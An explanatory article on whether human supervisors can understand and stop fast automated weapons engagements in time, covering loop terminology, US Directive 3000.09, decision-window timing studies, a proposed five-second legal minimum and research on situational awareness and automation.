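# Human supervision of fast automated targeting: can the supervisor understand and stop an attack in time?

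## What supervising an automated weapon means, and the argument that it cannot work

A supervised automated weapon finds, selects and attacks targets on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Armed forces have used such weapons for about half a century, chiefly to shoot down missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a crew to aim at by hand. Examples include the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects warships at close range; Aegis, a combat system on US Navy warships; and the Patriot, a land-based air-defence missile system. A 2026 paper addressed to the US Congress by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, points out that each of these systems can, under defined conditions, fire without a person pulling the trigger for every shot.

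Commanders accept that an automated weapon will sometimes be wrong and rely on the person at the console to catch its mistakes. This supervisor matters more now because developers propose to extend automatic targeting from the open sky to ground combat and cities, and to replace fixed rules with machine learning. When an older rule-based system fired at the wrong object, engineers could at least trace the reason afterwards. A machine-learning system learns from examples and may fail without warning when the battlefield does not resemble them. A supervisor may therefore have to catch errors that no designer foresaw, possibly within seconds, and it is disputed whether people can do this.

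### From sensor to shot

The gun or missile is the last part of a targeting network, a set of linked sensors, software and weapons that detect, classify, rank and assign targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the lethal decision now lies in the network's software and not in "the thing that flies". Its main example of software that connects such a network is Delta, which the Ukrainian army uses on the battlefield. Delta takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and electronic-warfare receivers, along with reports that civilians send through chatbots.

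Suppose a network of this sort protects an air base. In the first step, detection, a radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes, and software discards those that look like rain, birds or the ground. Engineers have to compromise on the cut-off, because a low one lets in false alarms and a high one misses small or distant objects. The software then joins successive detections into a track, meaning one object the system is following, with its estimated position, motion and identity. To do this, it predicts where each known object should be at the next sweep and matches the new echoes to those predictions. When two aircraft cross, or when two radars place the same aircraft in slightly different spots, the matching can go wrong and the system may attach one object's history to another.

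Classification gives the track a label, such as drone, cruise missile, airliner, friend or unknown. The evidence includes speed, height, flight path, the radar echo, and whether the aircraft answers a coded radio query. Older systems apply written rules to this evidence, while newer ones may use a trained model that scores each possible label. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, detects an object by radar and then uses features such as its direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target, according to *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons.

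The software ranks the hostile tracks, usually by how soon each could strike and how much harm it would do. It then pairs each target with a weapon by checking which launcher can reach the target in time, how many interceptors remain, and whether a friendly aircraft is in the way. An engagement, meaning one attack on one target, begins when the software assigns the weapon and lasts until impact. The weapon launches at the moment the software has computed, and many missiles then steer themselves for the final stretch.

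A person can intervene at almost any of these stages. Before anyone switches the system on, a commander can restrict where it may fire, at what kinds of object and for how long. During classification, an operator can correct a label or try to reach the aircraft by radio. Later, the operator can change the ranking, take a weapon off a target, withhold permission to launch or order the whole system to hold fire. Crews can abort some missiles in flight but cannot stop shells once they are fired, so the last moment to stop an attack depends on the weapon. The decision window is the time between the display of a planned engagement and that last moment.

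Late interventions are also the hardest to get right, because early errors carry through to later stages. If the tracking software swaps two aircraft, classification starts from the wrong history, ranking prioritizes the wrong track, and the supervisor sees a hostile symbol with a missile already assigned to it. The display may look normal, so to stop the engagement for the right reason, the supervisor has to suspect an error made several stages earlier.

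### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role borrow the word "loop" from control engineering, where signals run from sensors to a controller and commands run back to the machinery. In 2015 Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American specialists in defence policy, described three types of control over weapons. Scharre, who later wrote *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version of that policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The table compares the three categories, as Americans for Responsible Innovation summarises them, with the nearest terms in the directive.

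| Category | What the system does | If the person does nothing | Nearest term in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Waits for a person's approval before each attack | No attack takes place | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| Human on the loop | Attacks unless a supervising person stops it | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
| Human out of the loop | Attacks when no person can observe and stop it in time | The attack goes ahead, and no one could have prevented it | Autonomous weapon system |

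The two vocabularies match only approximately, because the Department's main distinction is different. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes operator-supervised systems. A ship's gun that would fire if the sailor at the stop button did nothing is therefore an autonomous weapon under US policy, even if the sailor is attentive. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Department's revised text dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change makes little difference to the meaning, since the directive's glossary describes an operator as a person.

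This category is wider than many readers will expect. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" and find it in the work of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and numerous scholars. They point out that it includes missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. The width is useful for studying supervision because it keeps attention on weapons that are already in service and have a long record of use.

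A weapon can automate a great deal and still count as semi-autonomous. The Department allows such a system to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize the selected targets and decide when to fire. The operator must still choose the individual target or "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. The definition sets no minimum for how long or how closely the operator must examine a target before choosing it, which becomes important once software supplies the candidates.

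The Department describes operator-supervised systems as designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This wording describes the design's purpose rather than its measured performance, and it does not guarantee that the supervisor will prevent every wrong shot. A supervisor who misses one mistaken engagement but shuts the system down before a second has arguably done what the definition describes, even though this did not protect the people in the first aircraft.

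Scharre and Horowitz, by contrast, separate "on" from "out of" the loop by time. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the critical variable as the interval between a system's failure and a person's corrective action. A weapon can therefore move from one category to the other without anyone changing its settings. The same supervisor at the same console may be fully on the loop when a single slow aircraft approaches but out of it when twenty missiles arrive together. Much of the critics' case is that many weapons which armed forces describe as supervised belong in the bottom row of the table under the conditions for which they were built.

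Writers disagree about what these terms mean. *Warfare* applies "on the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and puts the Phalanx and Iron Dome out of the loop, because a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". It also classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area as out of the loop, even though a commander can turn it off. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, prefer to drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems, because they think that merely mentioning a human in the loop reassures the public while concealing what that human does. They want designers to state who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention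 has any effect.

### Approving an attack and stopping one

One question that Wilson and colleagues put to designers is whether the machine acts unless halted (veto) or only on a positive instruction (approval). The difference matters when no instruction arrives, which can happen because the operator is unsure, distracted or busy with another track, or because the data link has failed. In all these cases, a system that requires approval does not attack, while one that acts unless vetoed proceeds.

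Neither default is always safe. If a weapon needs approval to fire and the operator doesn't respond, a real missile may kill the ship's crew, which is why navies accept automatic fire for close defence. If the track is an airliner, the same lack of response saves it. The default therefore determines which error an inattentive or overloaded operator will make. The Department of Defense makes a choice of this kind when it exempts some supervised weapons from its special senior review, including those that strike materiel to defend crewed ships and bases from "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption is understandable given the danger to the crews, but it covers situations in which a supervisor is likely to have the least time to think.

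A system that attacks unless the supervisor vetoes also leaves a poorer record than one that requires approval. An approval shows that somebody at least pressed a button. If there was no veto, the supervisor might have considered the target and judged it valid, or might never have looked, and an investigator who has only the engagement log cannot tell which.

Operators must also know which default is in force, and this is not always obvious. In one of the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, an order to bring launchers to readiness set off an automatic engagement that the officer in charge had not intended.

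Public debate often confuses supervised weapons with decision-support systems, software that proposes targets and leaves the decision to a person. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone video. As Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it, "the algorithm surfaces targets, and humans decide what to do with them". Its paper cites reporting that US forces used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model inside it, in the 2026 war with Iran. The same paper then uses Patriot engagements that lasted seconds to show why supervision fails.

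In both cases, a person may accept a machine's output without examining it. A Patriot crew under attack has to decide before the incoming missile arrives, and the danger is that nobody vetoes a mistaken launch in time. An analyst with a list of proposed buildings, by contrast, can often let an item wait, and no bomb falls if the analyst does nothing. The pressure on the analyst comes from the length of the list and from commanders who want strikes quickly, which makes it more likely that someone will approve a target too easily. Evidence about missed vetoes therefore doesn't necessarily apply to careless approvals, and a rule that guarantees a few seconds per target would help the analyst much less than it would help the crew.

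The distinction between approving an attack and supervising one may not last long. Bondar and Mande expect that the software directing drones and other weapons will soon select and engage targets without an operator in the loop. When it does, they want the Department to treat the software itself as an autonomous weapon. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and they argue that the revision will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon in this way. The technical change could be quite small. If a network already ranks targets and pairs them with weapons, changing the default at the point of launch may be enough to make the person who approved attacks into one who supervises them.

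### The critics' argument

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, supervision by a human on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions" and turns into rubber-stamping. The group blames short decision windows, machines that work faster than people can think, and people's readiness to believe the machine. Psychologists would add that monitoring itself affects the person doing it. Together, these points form the following argument.

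1. A veto gives a supervisor control over an engagement only if the supervisor can notice an error, understand it, decide to stop the engagement and act on that decision, all before the last stopping moment.
2. Fast targeting networks leave too little time for this.
3. People who monitor an automated task instead of doing it lose the understanding that they would need.
4. People who work with a machine that is usually right come to trust it, and their trust suppresses the doubt that would make them look for an error.
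5. The veto over a fast targeting network is therefore nominal. The supervisor has the authority to stop a wrong attack but cannot be expected to do so.

The opening premise sets a standard of control that is more exact than the language common in diplomacy. It requires four mental and physical steps by a deadline, which an experimenter could test. Campaigners and governments have argued for years about "meaningful" human control. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) objects that the word is too vague and proposes a standard grounded in "deliberate, conscious judgment".

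The supervisor has to complete all four steps to stop an attack, so failure at any one of them is enough for the veto to fail. Critics do not need every premise about human limits to hold in every case. For example, a supervisor may have ample time but trust a false label, or may be well informed and suspicious but act too late. Defenders of the veto have a harder task, because they must show that a supervisor can have time, understanding and doubt at once.

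The obstacles also make one another worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites research that automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, grows stronger as time runs short. Someone who has lost track of events needs longer to recover, so the time that would be enough for an alert operator is too short for a passive one. Psychologists call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem. Despite the name, it affects people who are formally on the loop and have a working stop button.

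The argument is weakest as a claim about all supervised weapons. How much time is "too little", how far understanding decays and how strongly trust distorts judgement are empirical questions, and the answers will differ between a ship's gun and a network that hunts vehicles over several hours. Findings about the fastest systems therefore cannot by themselves show that supervision fails for every weapon. Supervision can also be "nominal" to different degrees, and a veto that catches only some errors still has some value, though less than its advocates promise. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that oversight can be real in principle, but only if operators understand the targeting system, grasp the situation around the engagement and can question the machine's output. It objects that armed forces rarely secure those conditions when events move fast.

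Defenders of human supervision have two main replies. The first is that the standard in the opening premise is right, but designers and commanders can meet it by building the display, training the crew and pacing the system so that the supervisor has time to act and reason to doubt. The second is that the standard is wrong, because a commander can control a weapon by fixing in advance what it may attack, where and for how long, without relying on anyone's last-second veto.

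## How much time a veto needs and how much the system leaves

The critics' second premise is that fast targeting networks leave a supervisor too little time. Engineers can test this for a particular weapon and crew by measuring how long a person takes to stop an engagement and comparing that with the decision window.

### The condition for a possible veto

A supervisor can stop an engagement only if this holds:

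*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + signal delay ≤ decision window*

The time needed for a veto starts when the planned engagement appears on the display. Noticing it takes longer if the supervisor is watching another part of the screen, talking to headquarters or still dealing with the previous alarm. To understand it, the supervisor must work out what the object is, what it is doing and why the software proposes to attack it. This takes longer when the sky is crowded, the evidence conflicts or a check depends on somebody else, such as a pilot who has to answer a radio call. The supervisor then decides and acts, and each menu or confirmation box adds time. Signal delay is the time the order needs to reach the weapon. It hardly matters over a cable aboard a ship, but over a satellite link or a jammed radio channel it may take up much of the time available.

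Slow communications can delay both the data the supervisor sees and the veto the supervisor sends. If sensor data reach the console two seconds late, the supervisor has two seconds less to decide, because the last moment at which the engagement can be stopped hasn't changed. The veto then has to travel back over the same network, and any delay there shortens the time further.

Psychologists have a well-known formula for one part of the sum, the choice among known responses. In experiments begun in 1951, the British psychologist William Hick arranged ten lamps in a circle, paired each with a key, and timed how fast people pressed the right key when a lamp lit up. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. Hick's law, in the version that *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* describes as the more plausible, can be written as

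*T = T₀ + a × log₂ N*

where *T* is the average reaction time, *N* the number of equally likely alternatives, *T₀* a fixed time for sensing and moving, and *a* the time that each doubling of the alternatives adds. In easy laboratory tasks that is 30 to 40 milliseconds, according to *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*. Going from two possible responses to sixteen, which is three doublings, would therefore cost a supervisor about a tenth of a second. Practice reduces even this: *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which the number of choices made no difference to well-trained people.

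Removing buttons from a console therefore won't save enough time to fix a veto that is several seconds too slow. Hick's law describes people who already know which response goes with each signal, but a supervisor's main difficulty comes earlier, in finding out whether an object shown as hostile really is hostile. The law also doesn't cover searching an unsorted list for one doubtful track, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the list.

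Simultaneous engagements reduce the supervisor's ability to veto far more. In an illustrative case with invented numbers, six engagements appear at once, the supervisor has 12 seconds to veto them, and each takes 7 seconds to review. The supervisor finishes the first review after 7 seconds, but the second would end at 14 seconds, 2 seconds too late. Five of the six attacks go ahead without a completed review, although the supervisor was alert, competent and never idle. Dividing the time evenly would leave 2 seconds for each engagement, too little to review any of them. If one of the six is a mistake and nothing distinguishes it from the others, the supervisor has a one-in-six chance of reviewing it first.

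If the same six engagements had arrived 7 seconds apart, one person could have reviewed them all. If they had arrived 5 seconds apart, the first three reviews would have ended in time, but the fourth would have ended a second too late. The average workload is therefore a poor guide to whether a supervisor has time to veto an engagement at the busiest moment, and an enemy who fires in salvos is trying to create such moments.

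Designers can sometimes give the supervisor more time by making the weapon wait, but the evidence gets older during the wait. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a simulated swarm of drones and ground vehicles that responds to an intruder only after a supervisor approves. When approval came 0, 5 or 10 seconds after the first confirmed threat, the mission went ahead in all 20 runs at each setting. When approval took 20 seconds, the mission never went ahead, because the record of the threat had expired. The paper recommends choosing an expiry time that accounts for the supervisor's likely decision time as well as how often the sensors report. A later expiry gives the supervisor longer to decide but raises the risk of an attack based on outdated evidence.

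### How many systems one person can supervise

A related calculation estimates the maximum number of vehicles or weapons one person can supervise during a whole mission. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out and estimate it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that performance.

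*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to four other drones for 15 seconds each, so one operator can handle at most five drones.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, considered this too generous, because it assumes that every vehicle gets attention the moment it needs it. People solve complex problems one at a time, so vehicles queue. An operator may also fail to realise that a vehicle is in trouble, and then it waits without anyone knowing that it is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell added both kinds of waiting to the denominator:

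*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

With 15 seconds of waiting, the drones in the example give 60 / 30 + 1, and the limit falls from five to three.

Even without any waiting, an operator with the original figure of five drones has no spare time, because 15 seconds of work on each fills the whole 75-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Four drones would keep the operator busy for 80 per cent of the time and three for 60 per cent, so staying within that threshold would again limit the operator to three.

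To measure waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air-defence targets. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Across all versions, a drone waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed its problem and 35 seconds when it was in a queue. Including the measured waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 per cent.

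The version with the veto had the smallest reduction, 36 per cent. Automation relieved the operators, but they still lost time to problems they had not noticed. Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. They also measured waiting time, not whether people vetoed the right shots.

Fan-out describes averages over a mission, and it suits tasks in which delay is only a nuisance. A neglected drone in the experiment might circle for a few extra minutes, but a supervisor cannot make up for a missed veto later. They can stay well within the fan-out limit for an hour and still fail the time condition in the 12 seconds when six engagements arrive together.

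### What studies of drivers reveal about the time to understand

Much of the evidence on how quickly a passive observer can grasp a scene comes from research on self-driving cars that hand control back to the driver when they reach a limit. Lu, Coster and de Winter (*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, 2017) showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane road from the driver's seat, including the view in the mirrors. Each person watched 24 videos, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each video, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or the same speed.

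Participants learned different things at different rates. Their errors in judging how far to the left or right a car was did not improve significantly with videos longer than 3 seconds. The number of cars they placed became more accurate up to about 7 seconds, and the cars' positions up to about 12. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the length of the longest video. Lu and colleagues explain that people must find the cars before they can follow how each one moves. This order is awkward for anyone supervising a weapon, because speed and flight path help distinguish an airliner from a missile.

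Real drivers may well need longer. The participants were young people at an engineering university who knew what they would have to reproduce and had no other task, and the cars around them never braked or changed lanes. Participants who felt short of time did not necessarily perform worse, so a supervisor's report of having had "enough time" is weak evidence that the time was enough.

In other experiments, drivers actually had to take over. In one that Lu and colleagues summarise, few people passed a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, but they drove considerably more safely with 5 or 8 seconds. In another, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when driving themselves. *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, from SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, reports an experiment in which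 fifty people played a computer game while a simulated car drove itself. People with 4 seconds' warning looked at 29 per cent of the latent hazards, and people with 6 seconds looked at 47 per cent. In 2020, Lu, Happee and de Winter estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness.

The newest review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), examined 100 articles and shows that people need much less time to respond than to respond well. An earlier analysis of 520 cases, which the review cites, found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the warning to begin deliberately steering or braking, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Researchers recommended total warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. These exceeded drivers' response times by an average of 6 seconds,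 typically leaving more than twice as much time after the first response as before it.

A timetable based on averages would also fail many people, because a minority of drivers respond far more slowly than the rest. Response times also depend on circumstances. In figures that Liang and colleagues reproduce, young drivers with no other task responded in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Awareness does not guarantee a good response either. In the simulator experiment in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), awareness made drivers respond sooner, especially in reflex actions, but it was not the main influence on how well they took over. Drivers may also dismiss very long warnings as false alarms. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time suits everyone, and would rather have the car predict how long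 the driver needs and add a buffer.

The order of magnitude from the driving studies also applies to weapons. People who have been watching passively need seconds to build a picture of a few moving objects, and some need many seconds. The exact figures don't apply, and it isn't obvious whether they are too high or too low for a weapons supervisor. Pressing a stop button is simpler than steering round a wreck, and a trained crew may have followed a track for minutes before the engagement appears. On the other hand, a car warns its driver when the automation needs help, whereas a mistaken engagement can look like a correct one on the display. Drivers also rarely have to work out whether the object ahead is a car, while a weapons supervisor has to judge whether software has labelled a symbol correctly, perhaps while under attack and afraid that a needless veto will kill the crew.

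### A five-second legal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to turn findings of this kind into law. Its 2026 paper proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided that Congress was notified, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the group, defends the five-second minimum in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. Viteznik argues that people cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation in less than roughly three seconds, that understanding improves up to about seven seconds and only slowly after that, and that delay begins to cause real problems at around ten seconds.

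The driving research supports these limits less firmly than the argument requires. Lu, Coster and de Winter, whom the group's paper cites, tested three seconds and seven but not five. The levelling-off at seven seconds applies to the number of cars, while the positions took up to 12 seconds and the speeds took longer. They concluded that nobody can recommend one warning time for all situations, because the time needed depends so strongly on the traffic. The ten-second limit comes from research on combat identification, in which people became significantly worse at identifying others when position reports arrived about ten seconds late. That finding concerns old data, so it does not establish how long a person with fresh data can usefully think.

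Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a minimum of five seconds, but its own paper gives critics reason to think that is too short for a supervisor to understand anything. The paper argues that the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, and it cites the Patriot crew that had less than ten seconds before shooting down an allied Tornado in 2003. The group concedes that five seconds is the lower bound of what is workable and guarantees nothing without training and a good display. Viteznik adds that the armed forces could demand longer windows where many civilians are present or the target is ambiguous. The proposal is defensible as a minimum, but a supervisor with only five seconds would have little chance of discovering a subtle error.

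The wording leaves two larger gaps. First, a five-second window for each engagement does not guarantee the supervisor five seconds to consider each one. If six begin together, the supervisor has less than one second per target, and the weapon still complies. Second, the group expects the rule to make human approval the normal way of operating, but a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless somebody objects would also comply. To prevent this, the group would need a second rule, about what the weapon does when nobody responds.

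Viteznik keeps the five-second delay for attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical, but exempts systems that destroy incoming rockets, shells and missiles. This division is sensible as long as the system identifies its targets correctly. If the software misidentifies an aircraft as a missile, the exemption removes the delay that a person might have used to save the aircraft. It would be better to base the exemption on what else could be in the sky. There is very little around a tank under rocket fire, but there may be an airliner near an air route.

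Other critics object that any delay is dangerous against a faster enemy. Viteznik accepts that a five-second minimum delay would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that fire at machine speed. The size of the disadvantage depends on the target. In five seconds, a missile flying at one kilometre per second comes five kilometres closer, which may decide whether a ship survives. A truck at 15 metres per second moves only 75 metres, and a drone that is already watching it loses little by waiting. The objection is therefore strong for missile defence, which the proposal largely exempts, and weaker for attacks on vehicles. It is somewhat stronger when two armed drones or ground vehicles fight each other, because either one can shoot first.

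Viteznik replies that American systems already live with delays from slow networks and buffered data. This only partly answers the objection, because forces would like to remove those delays, and a supervisor has nothing to look at during them. The essay also cites Aegis and Patriot as proof that fast systems can leave a human time to intervene, but it puts that time in the "low single-digit seconds". By that estimate, both systems might fall short of the proposed minimum and would need an exemption or a waiver.

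Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, reach a compromise similar to the five-second rule. Writing for a NATO-affiliated air power centre about hypersonic weapons, which leave defenders almost no time to respond, they prefer that a person actively consent to the machine's decisions instead of merely being able to object, except where the available time approaches zero.

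### Windows from milliseconds to minutes

How often the enemy leaves time for a veto depends on the type of weapon. The table gives rough classes, not guaranteed performance, because the time available in each engagement varies with the target's distance and speed.

| Type of system | Time available | Can a person stop it after launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle protection, such as Trophy and Iron Fist | Milliseconds | No |
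| Guns against rockets, shells and missiles | Seconds | Further rounds yes, rounds already fired no |
| Ship and air-defence missiles, such as Aegis and Patriot | Seconds, sometimes longer for a distant aircraft | Only if the missile still depends on or accepts signals from outside |
| Loitering weapons | Minutes of search, but possibly only seconds after a target is chosen | Yes, if the design allows it and the radio link holds |

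Vehicle protection systems detect an incoming rocket-propelled grenade or anti-tank missile and destroy it just before it hits. In one driving experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, people took half a second just to look up from another task, and such a system would have finished by then. No display or training can make a person fast enough to intervene. The crew controls the system by deciding when to switch it on, so it is misleading to call anyone its real-time supervisor.

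In ship and air defence, operators can veto an attack mainly when they have done most of the assessment before the system proposes it. If they have followed an aircraft for ten minutes, they may already know what it is, and they then need only enough time to decide, press the button and have the signal take effect. If the track first appears as a hostile missile seconds from impact, they have to assess it in those same seconds. The crew at a Patriot or Aegis console can therefore have enough time to veto an attack on one target but too little for the next.

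Loitering weapons are drones with a warhead that circle over an area, often for a long while, before diving on a target. A long flight does not necessarily give the supervisor long to decide, because the decision window opens only when the weapon displays a planned engagement. A drone that searches for forty minutes and dives as soon as its software finds a match may leave its supervisor no more time than a ship's missile would. If it keeps circling while someone examines the picture, the window can last for minutes, but the target may move away or shoot the drone down. Some models, such as the American Switchblade, also let the operator call off the attack during the final approach. The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, homes in on enemy radars and needs no operator once launched, so there is no decision window however long it flies.

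If a weapon can be aborted in flight, the supervisor can stop the attack until shortly before impact, rather than only until launch. For a missile with a thirty-second flight, that could make an otherwise impossible veto feasible. However, many homing missiles and torpedoes are "fire and forget", meaning they guide themselves after launch without further instructions. Others steer by a radar on the ship or launcher, and the crew can abort the attack by switching that radar off or sending a destruct order. The missile or its debris still comes down somewhere, so an abort is safer over open sea than over a town.

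A veto depends on the link between supervisor and weapon. If an enemy jams the link, the signal can be delayed indefinitely, and the veto fails even with minutes left before impact. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest military argument for letting weapons act alone, because a drone that waits for an answer is useless when no answer can arrive. It also notes that unintended attacks are most dangerous when the link is down, because nobody can call the weapon back.

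## What situational awareness requires, and how monitoring erodes it

Having enough time does little to help a supervisor who does not understand what is on the screen. The critics' third premise is that monitoring itself causes this lack of understanding. Psychologists have studied the effect for more than seventy years and broadly agree on its mechanisms, but they still dispute how strongly it affects trained professionals.

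### Three levels of awareness

The standard account of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) treats awareness as the basis of decisions in fast-changing work and divides it into three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next.

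Suppose an unidentified aircraft approaches a defended air base. At the first level, the supervisor notices a new track 60 kilometres away that is descending at 150 metres per second and has not answered the coded radio query. At the second level, the supervisor combines these facts with others. The aircraft is close to a civil air route, its speed would suit an airliner preparing to land, and a faulty radio would explain the silence as well as hostile intent. At the third level, the supervisor works out that an airliner should turn towards the nearby airport within a minute or so, whereas an attacker would keep coming.

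The supervisor also has to predict what the weapon will do. If the system assigns an interceptor to any unidentified aircraft that comes within 40 kilometres, this one will reach that range in a little over two minutes. A supervisor who understands what the aircraft is doing but has forgotten the 40-kilometre rule may still be waiting for the turn when the missile launches.

Each level depends on those below it, according to *Situational Awareness*, a guide from the engineering society IEEE. A supervisor who overlooks an aircraft's descent won't consider that it may be an airliner coming in to land. Perception doesn't guarantee comprehension, though, since a supervisor can read every figure correctly and still mistake a landing for an attack. Endsley identifies attention and working memory as the main bottlenecks. Experience reduces the load on both, because someone who has seen hundreds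 of landings recognises the pattern without reasoning through speed, height and heading one at a time.

Endsley developed a way to measure awareness during a simulation. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions. In the air-base example, the questions might be how many aircraft are within 60 kilometres, which of them are descending, and which one the system will engage next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record. This tests what operators know, which can differ a good deal from how well informed they feel.

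Critics of the method say that stopping the task disturbs it, and that blanking the screens favors operators with good memories, even though an operator who knows exactly where to find an aircraft's height may not need to remember it. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on and time how quickly people answer. Others ask questions only at the end, or have operators rate themselves. These methods do not all measure the same thing, and much of the later dispute over automation is about which of them validly measures situational awareness.

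### Why watching is different from doing

The oldest finding concerns vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. In work published in 1950, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They began to miss more double steps within the first half-hour. In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

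A weapons supervisor has one advantage over Mackworth's observers. A planned engagement normally appears as an alert, so the supervisor only has to recognize when it is wrong. Poor vigilance is harmful earlier, during the quiet period before the alert, when an inattentive supervisor fails to learn where the air routes run, which aircraft are late and which radar has been producing false echoes.

Passive processing, the second mechanism, affects even people who keep their eyes on the screen. Someone who tracks an aircraft by hand has to predict where it will go next, and every wrong prediction exposes a misunderstanding. Someone who only watches can accept each new position without predicting anything. Bainbridge says experienced operators carry in their heads the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw data, and these take time to build up. Operators who controlled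 a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system must act on minimal information.

Automation can also remove the feedback that would reveal a fault. Bainbridge points out that an automatic controller may "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. Similarly, if a radar loses an aircraft behind a hill, tracking software may keep moving the aircraft's symbol along its predicted path, although no sensor currently detects the aircraft. Unless the display marks the position as predicted, the supervisor will mistake it for an observation.

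In a mode error, a person misunderstands which setting a machine is in. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, gives the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. The Patriot officer whose readiness order set off an automatic engagement in 2003 faced a similar problem, because the order's effect depended on the system's state.

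Finally, skill fades without use. Bainbridge observes that a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. People find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need, and classroom teaching without practice does little to preserve it. Yet operators must usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. A very reliable system may therefore need the most operator training, because its operators get so little practice on the job. At one automated plant, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

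### Experiments on automation and awareness

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem in an experiment published in 1995. Students did a navigation task at five levels of control, from working unaided to full automation by an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying written rules. Two of the intermediate levels correspond to approval and veto. The program then failed, and the students had to decide for themselves.

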